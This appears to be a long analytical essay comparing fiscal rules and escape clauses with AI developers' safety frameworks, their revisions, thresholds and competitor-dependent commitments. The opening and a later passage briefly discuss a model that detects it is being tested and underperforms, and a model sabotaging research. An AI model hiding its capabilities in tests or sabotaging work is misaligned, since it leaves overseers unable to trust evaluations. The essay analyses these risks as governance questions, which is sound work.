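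In a made-up example, a model's output in 90% of a developer's tests includes a suspicion that it is being tested. The developer could no longer assume that the model responded to those tests as if they were real use.

But the number alone would not show that the model had changed its behaviour, or how well it can tell tests from real use. If the model had the same suspicion in 90% of ordinary conversations, the suspicion would not help it distinguish the two.

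The nearest fiscal equivalent is a spending ministry that hides unpaid bills from the finance ministry. The finance minister may then unknowingly publish a deficit figure that is too low. Fiscal researchers mostly assume that the government knows its true position and decides how much to reveal. An AI developer may not know its model's true capabilities, so making the developer more honest solves only part of the problem.

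### Which fiscal remedies carry over

Wider coverage is the easiest remedy to copy. The EU's deficit and debt figures cover central, regional and local government as well as social security, so a finance minister can't meet the limit by passing bills to the regions. Developers could likewise cover every model above a certain size, including those that only their staff use, and test both the version they deploy and a copy without safeguards. Portugal's payments to the metro show that something will always fall just outside the boundary, so developers should also publish a list of what they left out and why.

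Reconciling two sets of accounts is harder. Economists can detect hidden borrowing because a government has to owe the money to someone, so it appears in the debt sooner or later. Nothing forces an AI capability to appear anywhere until somebody uses it. But developers could compare their tests before release with what people manage to do with the model afterwards:

later result = original result + effect of new tools + unexplained gap

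Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks in the developer's tests. Six months later, outside testers get the same model to complete 60. The developer repeats its original tests with software tools released since then, and the model completes 40. The new tools therefore explain 10 of the 30 extra tasks and leave 20 unexplained. As with a stock-flow adjustment, one gap might have an innocent cause. If the gap is large and positive for model after model, the developer's tests are too weak, whether or not the developer intended them to be.

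Outside forecasts would address optimism. Frankel and Schreger found that, among euro members over the 3% limit, the bias in official one-year-ahead budget forecasts was smaller by 2.7% of GDP where an independent institution produced its own forecasts. They caution that governments that care about accurate forecasts are also more likely to set up such an institution. Their separate paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2013), found that governments in 31 countries were generally more over-optimistic than private forecasters. Governments that were much more optimistic than private forecasters were also more likely to be wrong, so a large gap between the two forecasts was a useful early warning.

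An AI developer could ask people with no stake in the release to predict, before testing starts, how its next model will score and whether it will reach each threshold. If most of them expected the model to reach a threshold and the company then reported a result far below it, the company would need to explain the difference, though there might be a good reason for it. These forecasters would have much less past data to work with than economists do, and it is unclear who should choose and pay them.

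Reducing the reward for ending up just below a threshold would also help. If a model that scores 49 can go on sale today and one that scores 51 must wait six months, a small change in the test is worth a great deal of money. If the requirements become stricter in stages as a model approaches the threshold, the same change is worth much less. The penalty should also be heavier for concealing a result than for reporting that a model crossed the threshold before its safeguards were ready. Otherwise the developer would risk little more by hiding the problem than by admitting it.

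Most of these remedies assume that the model performs as well as it can in tests, so they do little about a model that detects a test and underperforms. Comparing test results with later use helps most, because some of the evidence comes from real work. But the developer gets that evidence only after release, and a capability hidden in tests may not appear in ordinary use either.

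## Rewriting the rule

A government that is about to exceed its limit and can't hide the excess can still change the limit. An AI developer can do this more easily, because its own board approves the new text. Some changes fix flaws that experience has revealed, while others let an institution avoid doing what it promised. Outsiders struggle to tell these apart, partly because a limit's flaws tend to show up just when it starts to constrain the institution.

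### How governments change their limits

IMF economists find that more than two-thirds of countries have revised their fiscal rules since the pandemic, and that compliance has not improved. This is a little surprising, because loosening a rule should by itself raise compliance. A government with a 4% deficit breaks a 3% limit but would meet a 4.5% limit without reducing its deficit. But governments probably revise their rules most often when their finances are already in trouble, and some revisions change the type of rule instead of relaxing it. Even so, the figures give little support to the hope that governments comply better with newer rules.

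The EU's first big revision of its fiscal rules followed a breach by the two largest economies in the euro area. In 2003 Germany and France both had deficits of about 4% of GDP, above the 3% limit for a second year. The European Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to fines. The finance ministers had to approve the step, but that November too few of them voted for it, and they put the procedure on hold. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. The EU's highest court later annulled the decision to suspend the procedure.

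In March 2005 the member states agreed to relax the rules around the limit. Previously, a country could normally plead a severe downturn only if its GDP had fallen by at least 2% in a year. After the change, any fall in GDP qualified, as did a long period of very slow growth. Governments could also get more time to correct a deficit. The 3% limit stayed the same. The governments that agreed to the change included the two that had already breached the limit. Both countries' deficits were back under 3% by 2007, though a boom had lifted tax receipts across Europe.

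Britain changed how it measured debt. Its previous government had promised that debt would be falling as a share of GDP within five years, and in March 2024 it was on course to meet this target with only £8.9 billion to spare. In October a new government kept the promise of falling debt but switched to a broader measure, which subtracts financial assets such as student loans. If the government borrows £10 billion to lend to students and expects to get £7 billion back, debt rises by £10 billion on the old measure and by about £3 billion on the new one.

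The same Budget raised borrowing by an average of £32 billion a year, which would probably have broken the old rule. The Treasury needed only a vote in the House of Commons to change the rule, and the government had a large majority there. Economists had made a respectable case for the new measure for years, since a loan that people will repay is worth something, but the Treasury accepted it when it wanted to borrow more.

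Germany's debt brake was much harder to change, because it is part of the constitution. It limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP, or about €15 billion a year. In the election of February 2025, Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats campaigned on keeping it. In March, before the new parliament met, they voted with the Social Democrats and the Greens in the outgoing parliament to exempt most defence spending above 1% of GDP from the limit. They also created a twelve-year, €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit. The fund alone averages about €42 billion a year, nearly three times the deficit the brake allowed.

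The amendment needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers. In the new parliament, parties outside this group would have had enough seats to block the amendment, which explains the hurry. The incoming government had not yet broken the limit, but it could not have carried out its plans without doing so.

Although Germany's supermajority requirement did not save the limit, it forced Merz to win votes from the Greens, who would be in opposition. They obtained €100 billion of the fund for climate spending and a requirement that the money pay for additional investment. An AI company's board does not have to persuade a comparable opponent before changing its own rules.

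### What developers change and what they announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the first systematic measurement of how AI developers revise their frameworks. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 revisions. For twelve of these revisions, Zhu traced every commitment in the old text to its counterpart in the new one, producing 710 entries.

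A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose, or what followed from a result. Changing "will" to "may" was material, but renumbering a section was not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

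Three of the changes show how the coding worked. Meta used to promise not to release a model with a high level of risk, but now it may release one if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta disclosed this in its change log, so Zhu coded the change as announced. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but doesn't disclose that the discussions could become half as frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to deepen the testing of its models. The new version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log covers this difference, so Zhu coded the change as silent.

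Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Developers fully announced 140 of the changes (36%), partially announced 134 (34%) and did not mention 118 (30%). The study's main figure of 64% combines the last two groups, which a reader relying on the developers' explanations would miss partly or completely.

| Revision | Material changes | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | Not fully announced | Not mentioned at all |
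|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |

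Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Zhu coded changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and excluding them lowers the 75% figure to 70%. Developers have therefore loosened many old commitments while adding new ones, and these counts do not show whether the new ones are worth as much.

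Weakenings were also less visible. Developers failed to fully announce 70% of them, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Their explanations left out the subject entirely for 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so the difference was mainly that developers were vaguer about weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write change logs may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

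Claude models did most of the coding, and some of the documents came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases himself, but no second person coded the texts independently. When he gave a sample to two other Claude models, they agreed closely on which changes were material but less closely on how fully developers had announced them. The 30% headline rate is less stable than the 64% one. Before Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the rates were 53% and 67% respectively.

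The share of changes not fully announced also depends on how they are counted, and falls from 64% to 49% if a developer's explanation only has to mention one change in each section of the document. Eight revisions are too few to tell which kind of explanation works best. Developers that published a list left 61% of changes not fully announced and those that wrote an essay left 70%, but that difference could easily be chance.

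A redline is a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Four of them weakened a commitment. Anthropic had called the revision "mostly clarificatory", and someone who read only the two written summaries would have missed all or part of two of the changes.

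Several developers removed numbers from their rules. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version, whose definitions DeepMind described as "sharpened", refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", so outsiders no longer know how much faster progress has to be, or what period it is compared with. The new threshold also covers a model only if it has already accelerated research, whereas the old one covered any model that "can" do so.

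Naver, a South Korean developer, dropped a commitment to assess its systems early if their performance had increased sixfold. xAI had barred its models from lying in half or more of the cases on a test called MASK. That limit was generous, but anyone could have checked it. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with unquantified criteria for acceptable risk.

xAI has published no explanation of any of its four revisions. Zhu found 88 material changes in them, 43 of which weakened a commitment. In August 2025, for instance, xAI replaced a promise that outsiders would test its safeguards. Readers can discover these changes only by comparing the documents line by line, and only if they kept the old ones. Developers sometimes replace a file without even changing its version number. Meta did so in March 2025 and narrowed its framework, which had covered models that match the most advanced ones, to models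 that exceed them.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other developer and explained itself more fully than most, so its record is the easiest to criticise. The dates come from the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold buffer and added a threshold for AI research |
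| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the research threshold in two and dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and removed the unilateral commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports |
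| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the research threshold again and let fewer staff see fully unredacted Risk Reports |

The first three versions of Anthropic's policy lasted 13 months, five months and six weeks. Five versions then appeared in less than five months of 2026. Version 3.4 seems to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in mid-November the newest dated entry on the policy page was still Anthropic's August Risk Report.

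The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

The May 2025 version narrowed ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

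Anthropic argued that protection against these insiders would add little, because few employees could steal the weights and an amateur who wanted help with a biological weapon would be more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. For models that automate research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the model itself. These claims are specific enough for a security expert to dispute, but none of them depended on evidence that first became available in May 2025. A company that had found the stricter standard too hard to meet in time would have made the same change.

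The revision six weeks earlier had attracted less attention. Anthropic had promised that by the time it developed models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. It dropped this promise, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. As with the later revision, the reason was sensible, but the change came shortly before the original promise would have required some work.

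### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also contained promises about what Anthropic would do if the safeguards were late. For example, if a model still in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. In some cases it would delete the model's weights. Version 3.0 replaced these promises with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do.

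Anthropic had already begun to soften its commitment to pause. In 2023 it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In 2024 it replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", if necessary with temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic said at the time that it was maintaining its commitment, but Zhu counts the change as a silent weakening.

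Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but it could not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

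The second reason was political. The company had hoped that governments would step in as capabilities grew, but they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited RAND Corporation research that found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If a responsible developer stopped at that point, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

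Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily comply. It decided that this would betray the policy's purpose. That decision counts in its favour, since a quiet redefinition would have been harder to notice than an open retreat.

Critics of the change call it a broken promise. They argue that the commitment was valuable because Anthropic was supposed to keep it even when competitors went ahead. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that governments might be slow. On this view, it had learned little by 2026 except that it would lose a lot by keeping the promise.

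Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had written in favour of if-then commitments, answers this charge in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in the policy that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself to the policy.

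His reply shows that Anthropic did not breach the text, but a promise can matter because of what it leads other people to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that competitors copied such practices once they started losing candidates. This is some evidence that people responded to the company's reputation, but he does not say how many joined because of the commitment to pause. Anyone who did was relying on the impression that Karnofsky describes, and Anthropic had benefited from that impression for more than two years. Time-inconsistency theory predicts this sequence, but an honest company that had overestimated what it could do alone would have followed it too.

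GovAI takes a middle position. Its analysts think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow, and they value the new Risk Reports, though these still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. They worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Zhu's figures don't yet show this happening widely, but few companies have had time to react. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72% in later ones.

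On 30 November 2026, nine months after removing its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This complicates the argument, because a company can evidently hold back without having promised to. Anthropic had already noted in Version 3.1 that it might pause even where its remaining commitments did not require it.

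This weakens the prediction that a developer will always continue if it is free to. It does less to rebut the critics, because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time without breaking a commitment. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. If he does, the company will again have a rule it could later rewrite.

### Moving the AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other part of its policy. It began in 2024 as a single threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split it into two, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 3.0 of the policy made the subject part of a wider category of automated research, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 both changed how Anthropic decides whether a model or a trend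 has crossed the threshold.

The July change settled an awkward case. Suppose AI progress would have slowed down without AI tools, because the easy ideas had run out, but the tools kept it going at its old pace. Progress is then much faster than it would have been, yet no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not count. To reach the threshold through faster progress, the pace now has to be at least double two different baselines:

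required pace = 2 × the larger of (expected pace without much help from AI, fastest sustained past pace without it)

In a made-up example, progress ran at 100 units a year before AI tools made much difference. Without them it would now have fallen to 50, but with them it is still 100. That is double the expected pace, but the threshold requires double the fastest past pace, or 200. Even at 200, the threshold is met only if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

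Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, in which models build better models at an increasing pace, and that steady progress doesn't qualify. But in the example, half of all progress comes from AI tools, and staff may already understand less of what the company is doing. If the fear is loss of oversight rather than speed, it would have been better to resolve the old ambiguity the other way and count such a case as crossing the threshold.

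The timing invites suspicion because the new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agrees, though, that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low at the time. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold of 2 had not been reached. The estimate is so close to 2 that a change in the definition could easily determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

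Two facts count against the worst interpretation, that Anthropic changed the research threshold to avoid meeting it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the change, covering both of that summer's revised thresholds in its opening chapter. And in November, four months after the change, the company declared that it had met the research threshold anyway, based on what it expected from future models.

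In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He is less happy with the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now covers only models that can replace scarce human experts and might miss other routes to the same danger. More broadly, he expects any leading developer to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, so he thinks the written thresholds no longer have much effect on what developers do.

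Mowshowitz thinks it should be possible to loosen thresholds, because developers would otherwise never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. He also wants developers to sometimes follow a rule they have come to think is silly, even when it puts them at a real disadvantage. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they would keep a rule that mattered.

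### Telling learning from backsliding

Outsiders can judge a revision partly by how the institution made it. The five-question test below is an inference from the cases above and applies only when a revision loosens something.

1. Did the revision come from a scheduled review, or did an approaching limit prompt it?
2. Did anyone who would not benefit from the looser rule have to agree?
3. How long did outsiders have to object before it took effect?
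4. Did the institution list each change and its direction?
5. Does the looser rule apply to the budget or model that was about to break the old one, or only to later ones?

The last question matters most if the problem is present bias, the extra weight people give to the present. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from loosening a rule for a model that is ready now, but expects the loss of trust to cost it $120 million a year later. If it values everything in the future at 70% of its real worth, the cost feels like $84 million, so it loosens the rule. Now suppose a change can apply only to next year's model. The gain now feels like $70 million and the cost still feels like $84 million, because both are in the future, so the developer leaves the rule alone. If the rule were so bad that dropping it would gain $150 million, the gain would feel like $105 million, and the developer would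 still go ahead. A delay therefore prevents changes that are attractive only because of impatience, while still allowing worthwhile ones.

| Question | EU, 2005 | Germany, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted by a limit? | Yes, two large members were over it | Yes, the new spending would not have fitted | Yes, the standard was about to apply for the first time | Probably, since models were nearing the higher thresholds |
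| Who had to agree? | All the governments, including the two in breach | Two-thirds of both chambers, including a party outside the planned coalition | Anthropic's board, after consulting its Trust | Anthropic's board, after consulting its Trust |
| Notice | 16 months from the standoff to the agreement | About two weeks | Eight days before the model's release | None, as it took effect on the day of the announcement |
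| Changes listed? | Yes, in published legal texts | Yes, in the text of the amendment | Yes, in a redline and a change log | No, 58 of the 86 material changes were not fully announced |
| Applied to the case at hand? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the four revisions does well. All of them look like responses to pressure and took effect in time to relieve it. The EU's reform does best because it needed the consent of governments that were keeping to the limit, and everyone had more than a year to debate it. Germany's came with little notice but had to pass a demanding vote. Version 2.2 was a narrow change with a clear explanation that outsiders could at least check. Version 3.0 has the weakest record on procedure because Anthropic explained its reasons at length but didn't mention most of the changes. These included changes to a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need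 stronger safeguards, and to the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute would trigger a full assessment.

A revision can fail this test and still be right. Germany had good reasons to rearm quickly in 2025, and waiting for a scheduled review would have been foolish. Failing only means that the institution should have to show more evidence that the old rule was wrong, because the way it changed the rule gives others little reason to take its word.

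Developers could pass more easily if they wrote the procedure down in advance. A framework might allow its thresholds to be loosened only at a yearly review, with a redline showing whether each change loosens or tightens the framework, and only for models whose training starts at least six months later. In an emergency, the board could suspend a requirement for 60 days and publish its reasons. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against a wider range of insiders, delay it, or use the emergency provision and say so. If the company was right that those insiders posed little risk, it would have spent some money or time for almost no gain in safety. Anthropic's board could also repeal the procedure, unless someone outside the company had to consent.

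## Escape clauses

An escape clause is an exception, written in advance, that lets an institution relax its own rule in a crisis without breaking its commitment. Governments mostly write these clauses for emergencies like recessions and wars, while AI developers write them mainly in case a competitor behaves badly.

Suppose an earthquake leads a government with a 3% deficit limit to borrow 5% of GDP. Under an escape clause, it suspends the limit for, say, two years and then returns to it. It could instead revise the rule by raising the limit to 5%, which would still apply long after the rebuilding ended. It could permanently exempt rebuilding costs from the limit, as Germany did in 2025 with most defence spending above 1% of GDP. Or it could borrow the money and breach the rule. The deficit is the same in all four cases, but only the escape clause lets the government comply with its rule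 this year and keep the full limit for later years.

A government whose rule has no escape clause can still pass a special law to suspend it. Doing so is closer to revising the rule, because nobody agreed on the terms of the suspension before the emergency.

### What a sound clause needs

In the first months of the pandemic, Gbohoui and Medas, in *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, used the experience of many countries to describe a well-designed clause for the IMF. Most of their advice fits under five features:

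1. The clause names the events that trigger it. These should be outside the government's control and, if possible, measurable, such as a fall in GDP of a certain size.
2. Someone who does not benefit from the extra borrowing confirms that the event has happened.
3. The suspension has a time limit.
4. The government reports what it is doing under the clause while the suspension lasts.
5. The clause sets out a path back to the rule.

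To use its escape clause in 2020, Brazil's government asked Congress to declare a state of "public calamity", explained why, estimated the economic damage and gave an end date. In Ireland and Panama, the fiscal council gives an opinion before the government can use the escape clause.

An escape clause can be too strict to be useful. Poland's clause covered wars and natural disasters but not pandemics, so in 2020 the government had to suspend its spending rule by other means. Panama's clause allowed too small a deficit, so its parliament passed a law permitting a larger one. Peru had a clause but suspended its rule by decree instead, which let the government avoid the clause's conditions for returning to the limit. If a clause doesn't cover a real emergency, the government will probably get around the rule in a way that has fewer safeguards.

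### Suspensions that outlast the emergency

Few fiscal rules had an escape clause when the financial crisis hit in 2008. Over the next two years, nearly 30% of countries with national rules changed or suspended them, according to an earlier edition of the IMF's survey of fiscal rules (Davoodi, Elger and colleagues, 2022). Many suspended their rules with no plan to return to them. By 2024, more than two-thirds of rules had an escape clause.

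The pandemic was the first big test of these clauses. Alonso and colleagues count 52 active escape clauses in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than two a year in the 2010s. The number fell slowly, to 48 in 2021, 38 in 2022 and 36 in 2023, then dropped to 10 in 2024. Much of that last drop probably came from the end of the EU's clause, which covered 27 countries.

Some evidence suggests that escape clauses help. *Committed to Flexible Fiscal Rules* (Grosse-Steffen, Pagenhardt and Rieth, 2021) studies what happens after large natural disasters, which strike countries whether or not they have a fiscal rule. GDP and household spending held up better in countries with rules, whose governments gave their economies more support. This depended on the governments having room to borrow and an escape clause. However, countries do not adopt fiscal rules at random, so those with rules may have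 coped better partly for other reasons.

Many escape clauses name a trigger but no duration, and Acalin and colleagues find that this often leads to extensions of three to four years, even after the shock has passed. Iceland activated its clause after an airline went bankrupt, then extended it through 2025 because of the pandemic. When clauses do set a time limit, it averages only 1.7 years.

A long suspension has much the same effect as an exemption. Acalin and colleagues simulated a government that spends an extra 1% of GDP a year on public investment for ten years, borrowing outside its normal limit to do so. If its debt starts at 60% of GDP, the debt rises by 8 to 10 percentage points and later falls, and each extra euro of investment eventually adds more than a euro to output. If the debt starts at 110% or 140% of GDP, it can rise by 15 to 24 points in a decade without levelling off,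 and each extra euro adds less than 50 cents.

These results come from a model, and real governments might react sooner. But the results explain why Acalin and colleagues advise against using an escape clause to pay for a long investment programme. Acalin and colleagues also warn that exempting one kind of spending gives ministries a reason to relabel other spending to fit.

### The EU's general clause

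The EU added a general escape clause to its fiscal rules in 2011. It covered all member states at once if the euro area or the EU as a whole suffered a severe downturn. In March 2020 the European Commission proposed using it for the first time, and the finance ministers agreed within days.

The trigger was very clear, but nobody set an end date. The Commission later said it would decide when to end the clause mainly by whether economic activity had returned to its pre-pandemic level. That had happened by the end of 2021, but the clause stayed in force until the end of 2023. The Commission justified the final year by citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices.

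Those were good reasons for caution, but the EU's economy grew by more than 3% in 2022, which is hard to describe as a severe downturn. Governments had activated the clause for one emergency and kept it active for another that might not have met the original test. The 2024 reform of the EU's rules limited the general clause to one year at a time, so ministers must now decide each year whether to renew it.

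### The national clauses for defence

The EU also has an escape clause for individual countries. A government asks to use it, the Commission assesses the request, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, decides. Exceptional circumstances outside the country's control must have a major effect on its public finances, and the extra spending must not endanger those finances in the medium term. On 8 July 2025 the Council activated this clause for 15 countries at once so that they could spend more on defence.

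The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation of 8 July 2025 Allowing Portugal to deviate* (2025) lets Portugal, from 2025 to 2028, exceed its agreed spending path by as much as its defence spending has risen since 2021, up to 1.5% of GDP a year. Portugal spent 0.8% of GDP on defence in 2021 and plans to reach 1.3% by 2028, so under that plan it could exceed the path by only 0.5% of GDP. It must report its defence spending to the EU's statistical agency, which makes it harder to use the allowance for something else.

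This clause is better designed than the general one was in 2020, because it has a cap, an end date and a specific reporting duty. The end date is slightly flexible, since Portugal can still exceed its path after 2028 to pay for equipment ordered before then.

The trigger is the weakest part of the clause because, although no EU government controls Russia's war against Ukraine, each one decides how much to spend on weapons, and most expect to keep spending more for a long time. A temporary clause can give them time to find the money for a permanent increase, but it can't provide that money. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects strong pressure for cuts when the clause lapses, with social budgets the most exposed. The European Fiscal Board (2026) has criticised the "extensive interpretation" of the clause and urged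 governments to plan for permanently higher defence spending before it expires.

The clause has also come to cover more countries and more kinds of spending. In June 2026 Spain became the 18th country to use it, according to Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility*. That month the Commission said it would let countries use some of their allowance to reduce their dependence on fossil fuels. This energy spending is limited to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total over three years, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). Di Capua's *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* (2026) reports that Italy then asked to use the clause for both defence and energy, and that the ministers approved its request on 9 November.

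The overall cap is still 1.5%, so the change lets countries spend the same allowance on more things. But 19 of the 27 governments represented in the Council now have their own clause, which gives each of them a reason to be lenient when another government asks for one. This is why the second feature requires someone who does not benefit.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI has the clearest escape clause of any AI developer. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

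The last condition is a good one, and fiscal clauses rarely have anything like it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met all the conditions. The clause also has no time limit, so if the other developer's model stays on the market for years, an exemption meant for exceptional circumstances could become permanent.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It describes some protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company's own adoption of its protocols may depend on whether similar organisations adopt them. It does not say how many others would have to decline to adopt the protocols before Google DeepMind could do the same, or what the company would then tell the public.

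Some developers build a comparison with other available tools into the threshold itself. Meta's 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Microsoft's 2025 framework considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including models they can download. Under tests like these, a rival's release can lift a restriction without anyone invoking an escape clause, because once one dangerous model is freely available, the next is no longer unique. This works like an exemption that can widen as rivals release more models, and outsiders may not notice because the company has no decision to announce.

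Stelling and colleagues warn that when several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could weaken across the industry over time.

### Anthropic's clauses work in reverse

Anthropic used to have a clause much like OpenAI's, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The February 2026 rewrite removed Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause, and the company now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, most of which depend on its competitors. The first two rows below concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

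| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
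| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The fourth row follows from the first two, though it does not appear in the policy. The second promise applies only when there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

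Under a fiscal rule, a deficit limit applies unless someone shows that there is an emergency, so a government that cannot prove its case has to keep to the limit. Uncertainty has the opposite effect on Anthropic's promises to delay, which apply only once there is clear or strong evidence about its competitors. The company says it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

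The arrangement lets other developers hold Anthropic to a higher standard. If they all publish convincing evidence that their models are safe, Anthropic has to match them or wait. Anthropic hopes that commitments like these will help avoid a race to the bottom. It declared in November that it had met the research threshold, so the scenarios are no longer a distant possibility.

### Marginal risk

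Anthropic also has a rule for decisions that rely on marginal risk, the risk its own model adds to the risk from its rivals' models. If it judges that the industry's models pose a high risk overall, and uses marginal risk as part of its reason for going ahead, its Risk Report has to cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
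- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

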